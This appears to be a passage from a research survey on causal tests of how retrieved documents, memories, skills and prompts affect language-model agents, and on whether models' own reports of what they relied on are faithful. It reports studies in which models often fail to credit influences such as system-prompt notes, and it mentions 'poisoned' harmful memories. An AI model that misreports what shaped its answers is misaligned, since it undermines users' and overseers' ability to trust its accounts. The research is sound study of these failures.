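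Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model selects supplied facts in the same way as remembered ones. They gave prompts with two made-up records, "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep", and found a direction that separated requests for the first record from requests for the second. After similar subtractions from this direction, they removed what remained of it while the model processed questions that named two countries and asked for the continent of one. Across three models and three answer formats, the removal had a consistent effect only for Qwen with adjectives such as "African", and that effect was small. The two kinds of selection may work differently, but one direction failing to transfer is not enough to show that they do.

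## Tests on agents, memory stores and multi-step pipelines

The experiments so far changed one prompt and measured one answer. An agent might search several times, using what it reads to improve each query, until it can answer. Everything it reads and writes stays in the prompt. If an experimenter deletes a document from the first results, the agent may search for something else and read different documents.

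*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search found a passage saying that Linda Lingle held that office from 2002 to 2010. The passage does not mention her party, so a model could not answer from it alone. But the agent used her name in its next query, which found a passage naming the party.

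### Splitting a document's effect

The Lingle passage can affect the answer in two ways. The agent may take something from it when it writes the answer, and the passage also led the agent to a second passage. Here are some invented probabilities of the right answer:

| | Second passage in the prompt | Second passage missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lingle passage present | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Lingle passage deleted | 0.85 | 0.20 |

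Suppose the agent finds the second passage only if it has read the Lingle passage. Deleting the Lingle passage then lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.20, a total effect of 0.70. If the second passage stays in the prompt, the deletion lowers the probability only to 0.85. In the terms used for the railway bridge, this 0.05 drop is the total direct effect. The other 0.65 is the pure indirect effect, which comes from the agent no longer finding the second passage.

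Longer trajectories are harder to split up. Let $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_3$ be the documents from three successive searches, and $A$ the answer:

$$D_1 \to D_2 \to D_3 \to A, \qquad D_1 \to D_3, \qquad D_1 \to A, \qquad D_2 \to A.$$

Earlier documents affect later ones through the agent's queries. Suppose we want to know how much of the effect of $D_1$ on the answer passes through $D_3$. The documents in $D_2$ confound the relationship between $D_3$ and the answer because they influence both, but they are themselves a result of $D_1$. Someone working from logs has no good way to handle this kind of confounder. Ignoring $D_2$ leaves the confounding in place, while comparing only trajectories with the same $D_2$ discards any effect $D_1$ had through $D_2$. The same problem arose in the example of the drug that disturbed patients' sleep.

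Running the agent solves part of this problem. To find the total effect of $D_1$, the experimenter deletes it and lets the agent continue. To separate its direct effect from its effect through everything that came later, the experimenter can treat $D_2$, $D_3$ and the agent's notes as a single mediator. The effect through $D_3$ alone is still hard to measure, because the agent would need to see one version of $D_2$ when it wrote the third query and another when it wrote the answer. An experimenter can build such a prompt, but the agent's notes would then refer to documents that are no longer there.

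### Replaying a trajectory or running it again

In a fixed replay, the experimenter deletes a document, keeps every later query, result and note, and asks only for a new final answer. In a rerun, the experimenter keeps everything up to the deletion and lets the agent carry on. For the Lingle passage, the replay would give an effect of 0.05 and the rerun 0.70. The replay is the better test of which text the final answer drew on, while the rerun is better for deciding which documents a search engine should return to an agent.

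Replaying a run with a document deleted can understate what the agent took from that document, because later text often repeats its contents. Here, the agent's second query contains the name "Linda Lingle", so the name remains in the context after the document is deleted.

Reruns are noisier because a trivial change at an early step can change the agent's later steps, whatever the deleted document contained. This makes the controls used for single prompts, such as repeating the unaltered run and deleting something irrelevant, even more important. If a later search can return the deleted document, the rerun compares reading it at that step with reading it later, or perhaps never.

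### Static and causal usefulness

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used reruns to test the common assumption that a document is useful to a search agent if it helps a model answer the question on its own. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could search Wikipedia up to four times and saw at most ten paragraphs per search. On a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, they deleted each paragraph the agent had read, one at a time, and let the agent continue, which produced 23,322 results.

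They scored each deletion by the changes in the answer's F1, in how well the next query found the supporting paragraphs, and in the number of turns. They rescaled each change to run from 0 to 1 and added the three. A deletion that changed nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, so a score above 1.4 means the paragraph helped on balance. For static usefulness, they gave a model only the question and one paragraph, and measured how much the paragraph improved its answer.

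The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, which is almost none:

| | Helped the agent | Did not help the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a model on its own | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Did not help a model on its own | 35.7% | 61.0% |

They call the 35.7% "bridge evidence" but warn against reading much into its size. Only 3.3% of paragraphs helped a model on its own, so nearly every paragraph that helped the agent had to fall into this cell. If the two measures were independent, the cell would contain 35.6%. The model's average F1 was also very low, at 0.017 with a paragraph and 0.012 without, so the static measure had little variation for anything to correlate with. When they replaced it with two standard search scores, which vary much more, the correlation was still close to zero (−0.016). That check excluded the 59% of cases in which the two scores did not clearly agree.

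Noise in the reruns is a more serious concern. On average, deleting a paragraph improved the answer's F1 by 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Many deletions therefore changed the answer a lot, but the improvements and losses almost cancelled out. One would expect this if deletions often just pushed the agent onto a different path at random, and a largely random score would not correlate with anything. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues turned off random sampling, but they don't report rerunning the agent with nothing deleted or with a paragraph only reworded. The Lingle example shows that a static test can miss a crucial document. Finding out how often this happens would require several reruns per deletion.

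They explain bridge evidence as a source of names for later searches. Names that distinguished relevant paragraphs from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant paragraphs. But the count, as they describe it, does not exclude names already in the question, which are likely to appear both in relevant paragraphs and in later queries. They defined bridge paragraphs more strictly for this test, and names from those paragraphs reached the next query less often (3.2%) than names from paragraphs classed as useless (4.5%). They attribute this to the many irrelevant names in bridge paragraphs and treat the link between the distinguishing names and bridge evidence as inconclusive.

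One of their withdrawn findings shows how variables created by the treatment can mislead. Bridge evidence made up 22% of paragraphs when the rerun took two turns and 42% when it took four, which made it look as though harder questions relied on it more. But the length of the rerun is a result of the deletion and also forms part of the score, so longer reruns would have more bridge evidence even if the questions were equally hard.

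### When retrieval logs can show a memory's effect

Some agents keep notes from earlier conversations in a memory store and retrieve a few of them for each new question. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, study when the logs of such a system can show what a stored memory contributes. In their graph, retrieval is the mediator between the store and the answer. For a memory $m$ and a question $q$, the effect of having the memory in the store is

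$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \text{ retrieved} \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q),$$

where $U_R$ is the effect of having it in the prompt. If the system retrieves a memory 10% of the time, and the memory raises the probability of a right answer by 0.4 when it is in the prompt, then storing it raises that probability by 0.04.

If the system never retrieves a memory, deleting it from the store has no effect. A measured effect of zero correctly predicts what would happen if someone deleted the memory and left the search software unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the memory would help if the model received it. A system that discards memories with no measured effect would therefore discard vital ones that its search never finds, along with worthless ones.

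Estimating $U_R$ from logs requires comparable questions with and without the memory in the prompt. Ordinary search software is deterministic, so for a given question and store it either always retrieves a memory or never does. This violates positivity at the retrieval step, and Behnam and Wang found that such violations were common. The search never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in LongMemEval and 67% of those in LoCoMo, two benchmarks built from long conversations. In Mem0, a memory system already in use, the figure was 28%.

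To fix this, they reserve some of the prompt's six memory slots for memories drawn at random with known probabilities. With two reserved slots, 90 questions and a pool of 32 memories, each memory appears five or six times. A memory's estimated effect is the average score on questions where it appeared minus the average score on the others.

The comparison method, randomly removing memories from the store, left the retrieved memories unchanged 52% of the time. Its estimates scored 0.54 at telling required memories from the rest, barely above the chance level of 0.5, while those from random exposure scored 0.66. Random exposure's advantage came from memories that the search rarely or never found, and the two methods did equally well on memories that the search nearly always retrieved.

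A score of 0.66 is still modest, partly because most memories matter for very few questions. On LoCoMo, estimating a memory's effect separately for each question raised the score from 0.58 to 0.78. But these estimates did not help decide which memories to keep, because no combination of estimates from past questions correlated above 0.10 with a memory's contribution to new ones. Behnam and Wang therefore make no claim about retention.

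The pool also included the memories that the test questions required, which a working system could not know in advance. Pools chosen by three practical rules contained almost none of them. Questions that require several memories are a further obstacle. Answers were right about 20% of the time when any required memory was missing from the prompt and 73% of the time when all were present, so exposing only one of two required memories may show little effect.

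### Testing each memory before using it

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, dispenses with logs and tests each memory directly. GPT-4.1 answers the question without any memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. The method keeps the memory if it improves the answer's score and the altered version does not score higher still. These are the results on 87 questions adapted from LoCoMo:

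| Supplied context | Average score | Questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.429 | 3% |
| Memories chosen by intervention | 0.846 | 82% |
| Three memories most similar to the question | 0.839 | 78% |
| Whole conversation history | 0.515 | 22% |

The first two rows show that the answers almost certainly depended on the memories. The intervention method did only slightly better than a similarity search, even though it scored its trial answers against the correct answer and used the benchmark's labels to exclude harmful memories. A deployed agent would have neither the correct answer nor the labels, and Srivastava acknowledges that a usable version would have to predict the labels.

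Tested alone, useful memories raised the score by 0.307 on average, irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.033. The last figure probably understates the danger, because the model almost always failed without any memory, so a false one could hardly lower the score further. Adding the harmful memory to a prompt that already contained a useful one would be a better test.

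The similarity search was nearly that test, although it wasn't designed as one. Srivastava's figures imply that the search put 53 of the 54 harmful memories into prompts. Srivastava calls this "poisoned memory adoption", but it shows only that the memories were available to the model. The model still passed 78% of the questions, so it cannot have followed most of those memories.

### Skills that act without supplying facts

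A skill is a set of reusable instructions for a particular kind of task. A short description of the skill stays in the agent's prompt, and the agent can open the full instructions when it needs them. The description can therefore influence an agent that never reads the instructions.

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, ran three agents on office tasks with no skills and with each of three skill libraries. One question asked for a moving average of a customs-duty rate. Without skills, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 37.708%. With each of the libraries, it incorrectly answered 38.757%, although it never opened a skill. They link the change to the words "revised" and "customs" in two of the skill descriptions.

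The three matching wrong answers are weaker evidence than they look, because Tank and Nama ran each condition only once. If one of the four runs differed by chance, there was a one in four chance that it would be the run without skills, and they picked this example out of many questions. Repeated runs with only the descriptions present would be more convincing, especially alongside runs with unrelated descriptions of the same length. Tank and Nama also recommend a descriptions-only condition.

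The totals suggest that skill descriptions may also help. On spreadsheet tasks, adding one skill library fixed 62 tasks that an agent using MiniMax-M2.7 had failed without skills and broke 35 that it had passed. The agent opened no skill in 52 of the 62 fixed tasks. Across all agents, libraries and tasks, there were 553 fixed tasks and 324 broken ones. Some of these changes would have happened by chance. If an agent passes a task half the time with or without skills, comparing one run with skills to one without will show the task as fixed a quarter of the time and broken another quarter.

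An opened skill can also affect the answer by changing what the agent reads next, as the Lingle passage did. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much public-works spending had changed between 1934 and 1946. Without skills, it subtracted 407 from 549 and got the right answer. With skills, it subtracted 407 from 949, because the instructions had led it to the wrong figure for 1934. Tank and Nama attributed 59 of 81 broken tasks on financial documents to errors of this kind, though one person did all the classifying. A search for facts copied from the skill would miss such errors, because the wrong figure came from the financial documents.

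Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents a cleaned-up record of earlier attempts at a task, a skill written from those attempts, or neither. In 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 55.9% with the record and 59.1% with neither. A language model then classified how each skill had influenced the agent. It labelled 65.7% of cases as procedural guidance, such as an order of steps or a check to run, and only 4.5% as supplying knowledge the agent lacked.

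These labels are interpretations of transcripts and do not measure effects. Skills raised the success rate by less than 3 points over no help, so in many cases labelled as guidance, the agent would probably have done just as well without it. Procedure and fact also overlap, since a workaround for a missing software package is both.

A smaller comparison on 26 command-line tasks is more informative because it varied the text given to the agents. Agents succeeded 47.7% of the time with a short plan based on the task instructions, 59.2% with a template that told them to test first, 62.3% with the record and 79.2% with the skill. Procedural advice alone therefore did not account for the benefit of skills on these tasks, and their specific content mattered.

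It is also hard to tell from logs which skill helped. When Jiang and colleagues enlarged the library from 5 skills to 100, the intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents used, but the success rate changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related skills may have served as substitutes, or the agents may not have needed a skill. Running the agents with an empty library would help distinguish these explanations.

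### Editing an intermediate result

Some systems have the model write a structured intermediate result before its decision, partly so that people can correct that result. A teacher who changes an entry in a marking scheme, for example, expects the grade to change too. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether decisions follow such edits in 12 open models with up to 235 billion parameters. In their tasks, a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into a decision, so every edit has one correct consequence. They edited the intermediate result, left the original input in the prompt and asked the model for a new decision.

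Averaged over the 12 models, the decision agreed with the intermediate result this often:

| Intermediate result | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking scheme for a chemistry answer | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Answers to sub-questions about a claim | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Query that checks a statement against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Step-by-step trace of a computer program | 46% | 30% | 23% |

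Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first and last columns, which is large for every task except the table queries. They conclude that models treat these results as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". But even a model that relies entirely on the result would show a gap if it made occasional random slips. If it slipped 15% of the time, it would agree 85% of the time before the edit and only 72% of the time in both runs.

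Comparing the first two columns is fairer. Agreement fell by about 15 points for the claims and the program traces, fell only slightly for the marking schemes, and rose for the table queries. Models therefore seem to bypass the intermediate result much more on some tasks than on others.

The program traces are the clearest case. The largest model, from the Qwen3 family, gave answers that matched its own traces 74% of the time and edited ones 17% of the time. The model could still work out the output from the program, which remained in the prompt. Doing so is hard to call a mistake when the edited trace was false and the standard prompt did not mention that it might have been changed. In tests on two smaller models, however, instructions to trust the edited result over the original input did not reliably help.

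Models also followed edits that introduced an error more readily than edits that corrected one. The comparison is not quite fair, because Somov and colleagues could correct only results that a model had got wrong and introduce errors only into those it had got right, so the corrections probably fell on harder questions.

The gap shrank to less than 3 points in most cases when the model passed the intermediate result to a tool that applied the rule. This is a good way to build such a system, since the model only has to copy the result and the tool makes the decision. For the same reason, the smaller gap does not show that a model relies on the result when it makes the decision itself.

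### Predicting large effects from small audits

Rerunning long trajectories for every model and task takes a lot of compute, so a short test that predicts the outcome would be useful. *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) proposes one. An agent reads five posts in favour of office work or five matching posts in favour of remote work, then makes six decisions for a company, such as where to hire. Each decision has three options, scored from 0 for the most office-centred to 2 for the most remote-centred. The effect is the difference between the average scores after the two sets of posts.

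Usman then had agents read and react to 45 other posts over nine turns before making the same decisions. The main test used three models not used in designing the audit, which gave 18 combinations of model and decision. The correlation between the five-post and 45-post effects was 0.855. Using the five-post effect to predict the 45-post effect gave an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.44 for always predicting no effect. The predicted direction was correct in 12 of the 13 cases with a sizeable effect.

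The audit gave no false alarms but missed 4 of those 13 cases, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a longer set of documents will have little influence.

The earlier posts in this experiment did not affect which posts came next, but they did affect the agent's reactions, which stayed in the prompt. Usman also supplied the same 45 posts as a single collection, without reactions. Across seven models, those that the posts influenced most in one format also tended to be influenced most in the other, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between the five-post audit and the single collection was weaker and less certain (0.63, p = 0.07).

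The audit estimated the size of effects less accurately in newer systems. For three versions of GPT-5.6 running in OpenAI's Codex agent, it ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.95. But with the Sol version, five posts shifted the decisions by 0.33 on average, while 45 posts shifted them by only 0.08. None of the 18 effects of the longer sets was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All the posts were synthetic and concerned remote work, so an audit on another subject would need its own documents and a new check against full-length runs.

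## Comparing measured effects with what models say they used

A chatbot user usually can't rerun a question without the passage the chatbot was given, but can ask whether it used the passage. To find out how far to trust such reports, researchers ask a model what information it relied on, measure the effect of that information by intervention, and check whether the report matches the measured effect.

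### Scoring a model's report

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the experimenter inserts the word "secretly", its explanation of the second answer should mention that word. If the insertion doesn't change the answer, the explanation should leave the word out. Some earlier tests scored only cases where the inserted text changed the answer, so a model could get a perfect score by mentioning everything in its prompt.

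Zhou and colleagues score both kinds of case. They instruct a model to end its answer with a line that starts "RELIED ON" and names the information the answer depends on, or says "none". They then apply their removal test, which compares one answer given with the information and four given without it. The score is balanced accuracy:

$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{credited} \mid \text{influential}) + P(\text{not credited} \mid \text{non-influential})\big].$$

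A model that always credits the information scores 0.5, as does one that never credits it.

Removing passages is a convenient way to get labels because nobody has to judge why a model answered as it did. The labels are also specific to each model, which matters because one model may need a passage that another doesn't.

### Where the labels are wrong

The labels can be noisy when a model only sometimes knows the answer. In the bridge example, the model answers "1889" with probability 0.60 when it has no passage. If it answers "1889" with the passage and is then sampled four times without it, the passage would be labeled influential 18% of the time, non-influential 48% of the time, and left unscored otherwise. Most questions in the study were more clear-cut, and 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same when Zhou and colleagues simulated drawing new answers.

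Differences in wording cause other labeling errors. One question asked what keeps falling on the singer's head in a Burt Bacharach song, and the user suggested "raindrops". Without the suggestion, the model answered "rain" three times out of four. The judge, another language model, did not count "rain" and "raindrops" as the same answer, so the label wrongly marked the suggestion as influential. Annotators doubted 8 of the 100 labels they checked, all from cases where a trained model's report had disagreed with the label.

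A more basic problem, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that the test measures whether the answer depends on a piece of context, not whether the model relied on it internally. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it didn't recognize a phrase in the question and went with a search result. But it gave the same answer in three of the four runs without that result, so the test counted crediting the search as an error, even though the credit seems right for that response. Removing one piece at a time also misses redundant information. And the test counts a suggestion as non-influential if it pushes the model to an answer that is neither its original one nor the suggested one.

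*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) makes only one source available when the model answers, so the source doesn't have to be inferred from the answer. This gives cleaner labels, but it leaves out cases where the answer is in both the prompt and the model's memory.

### What models report without special training

Zhou and colleagues gave eleven proprietary models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each came with a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." These are some of the results:

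| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models rarely reported following a suggestion when it had influenced their answers. GPT-5 mini often did, but it also reported following suggestions almost as often when they had made no difference. Wrong suggestions influenced these models only 0.6% to 5.9% of the time on trivia and 3.1% to 11.8% of the time on misconceptions, so the first column is based on only 126 to 396 cases per model.

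### Training on removal labels

The team then trained open models to report more accurately, using a method called CREDIT. A model first answers questions with supplied information, writing its reasoning, an answer and a "RELIED ON" line. The removal test determines whether the information influenced each answer, and software rewrites only the last line to match. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. If not, the new line reads "none". The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them, even when the answer is wrong, so the training targets only the report. The team then fine-tunes the model on these edited responses.

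This raised balanced accuracy on user suggestions in a test set of 105 questions:

| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that agree with the suggestion, before | Answers that agree with the suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are the better test. Models rarely give a wrong answer that a user has suggested unless the suggestion influenced them, so a rule that credits the user whenever the answers match scored 0.94 to 0.99 on wrong suggestions, usually higher than the trained models' reports. On correct suggestions, the rule scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, while their trained reports scored 0.72 to 0.83. Trinh and colleagues found a similar difficulty with attribution methods, which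 were near chance at separating the context from the model's existing knowledge when the two overlapped.

The labels had to match the responses. Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 when it was trained on the same responses with the "RELIED ON" lines shuffled between them. Training it to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning raised the score for the reasoning to 0.74, but the score for its final line, the part a user would read, stayed at 0.50.

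Cheah and colleagues found a similar gap. After they fine-tuned models to predict whether an inserted phrase would change their answer, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still did poorly at mentioning influential phrases when explaining their answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a match between influence and mention raised the correlation between the two to as much as 0.664. Zhou and colleagues tried a simplified version of this reward, but the score stayed near chance (0.51). About 79% of their training cases were non-influential, so a model could earn most of the reward by never citing an influence. Their version omitted parts of the original setup, including the balancing of cases, so they draw no conclusion about the original method.

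### Transfer to other kinds of information

CREDIT's training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. Qwen3-8B also improved on two kinds of information it had not seen in training. Its score rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when a tag before the question gave a "verified answer", and from 0.68 to 0.79 when the user claimed to be an expert. The gain with the "verified answer" tag fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when the tag was worded differently.

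Training barely helped (0.62 to 0.63) with notes in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. When such a note stated an answer, the trained model almost always gave that answer, but it credited the note in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced it. This matters because users often can't see the system prompt.

On longer passages that argued for wrong answers to science questions, the score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 in three training runs. The untrained model credited the passage in 65% of cases where it made no difference, and training cut this to between 21% and 38%. With two conflicting pieces of information in the prompt, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.75. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models still credited it only 8% to 9% of the time.

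Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone lowered its score on tool results from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to report either the user's suggestion or no influence. In a separate check, it wrote "none" for 63 of 75 influential tool results. A model can therefore learn to report one kind of influence accurately without learning to report influence in general.

### Swapping stored states after the answer

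Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, study what determines what a model says it used. A transformer stores vectors called keys and values for each token in its KV cache, and later tokens attend to them. The vectors for a question depend on the document before it, so the same question can have different vectors in two runs with different documents.

The team let a model answer, edited the cache (a form of activation patching), and only then asked whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. They used up to 155 simple facts, and told the models to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew:

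| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| True: the capital of France is Paris | Paris | Document |
| False: the capital of France is Tokyo | Tokyo | Document |
| Irrelevant: the capital of Canada is Ottawa | Paris | Knowledge |
| Neutral: a sentence about snow | Paris | Knowledge |

They kept only runs with the expected answer and report, which was at least 92% of runs except for irrelevant documents on OLMo-3-7B (81% to 82%). The results therefore can't show how accurate such reports are in general. They show what makes a report change:

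| Edit after the answer | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the false document | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the irrelevant document with the true one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False-document run: use question states from an irrelevant-document run | 98% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Irrelevant-document run: use question states from a false-document run | 87% | 91% | 7% | 100% |
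| True-document run: use question and answer states from an irrelevant-document run | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Irrelevant-document run: use question and answer states from a true-document run | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the document never changed the report, although the models could quote the replacement. In the last two rows, both runs had the same question and the answer "Paris", so the text in the model's context stayed the same, but the report still changed every time. Swapping states between two runs with the same kind of document changed nothing.

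A repeat with Wikipedia paragraphs gave nearly the same results. Swapping the question and answer states together changed 97% to 100% of reports, and editing the document changed fewer than 2%.

The models differed when the team swapped only the question's states. Qwen3-32B almost always changed its report from "knowledge" to "document" but rarely the other way, while OLMo-3.1-32B did the opposite. Qwen3-32B's report also depended on its answer. Question states from a neutral run made it report "knowledge" 96% of the time when it had answered "Paris" from a true document, but only 26% of the time when it had answered "Tokyo" from a false one. This may be because the model also takes into account that "Tokyo" is wrong, and so unlikely to have come from memory. The answer's own stored states could also explain the difference.

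On the two smaller models, the team averaged the difference between the values stored after a true document and those stored after an irrelevant one. Shifting the question and answer values by three times this average reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, while random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

A shift in the same direction while the model was still answering moved 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's value to the remembered one, and 85% and 73% from the remembered value to the document's. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the stored state records which source the model was using or only whether the document was relevant. The result fits both explanations, because a model that treated the document as irrelevant would both answer from memory and report doing so.

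### Two standards for a correct report

The two studies intervene at different points and answer different questions:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Afendulev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they change | The prompt, before the answer | Stored states, after the answer |
| What they learn | Whether the answer depended on the information | What the report depends on |
| Expected report when a document supports an answer the model already knows | "None" | "Document" |

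In the last row, the two standards differ on what counts as correct. Afendulev and colleagues used only facts that a model could recall without an informative document. Removing the true document about Paris would therefore leave the answer unchanged, so crediting the document would be a false attribution under the removal test. Neither standard shows whether the model copied "Paris" from the document or recalled it.

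This may help explain the errors Zhou and colleagues found. In a sample of 50 false attributions by the trained Qwen3-8B, 48 credited information the model had not needed. If a model's report depends on a stored sign that relevant information was present, the model will tend to make this mistake. Afendulev and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, but without written reasoning and before this training, so the link is only a conjecture.

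### Access or inference

A model's correct report of what it used could come from access to the process that produced the answer, or from an inference that anyone could make from the question, the document and the answer.

The results of Zhou and colleagues are compatible with models inferring much of what they report about a suggestion's influence. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier given only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with a score of 0.78 (chance is 0.5). Adding the trained model's own report raised this to 0.87. When the classifier was also told whether the suggestion was correct, it scored 0.91 without the report, and adding the report raised the score by only 0.03. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their models introspect, and they argue that evidence of introspection would require cases where dependence on the suggestion can't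 be predicted from the supplied information.

The cache swaps are better evidence of access, because they changed the report without changing any visible words. A model that worked out its report afresh from the text would have given the same report after the swap. But the stored state may contain an inference from the text, made when the model first read the question. In the unedited runs, an outsider could predict every report by checking whether the document was about the country in the question. The swaps therefore show that the model uses an internal state it computed earlier, but not that this state contains anything about the process that couldn't be inferred from the text.

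*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter criterion, that a model with access to its own state should judge that state better than another model given the same prompt and output. The evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

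*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison closest to a removal test. It trained two models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. After training, a copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58% of the time. Without training, Qwen3-8B was right 9% of the time. The copy has an advantage because it can work out what it would say without the hint, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. This advantage doesn't require the copy to have a record of any earlier answer.

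Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that such predictions can track changes in a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour, but it changed somewhat anyway. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, even though none of its training examples had described that behaviour. Patches to internal states that shifted the model's answers also tended to shift its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that answering and explaining share some computation, as they would if the model predicted its behaviour by partly running through it again.

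A more direct test of access would keep the text the same and change the model's knowledge. An experimenter could train a copy of a model on the bridge's opening year, then give the original and the copy the same passage. Both would answer "1889", but removing the passage would change only the original's answer. If the original reported using the passage and the copy did not, the difference could not have come from the text. The copy might still have based its report on whether it had learned the year, without any record of how it had produced its answer.
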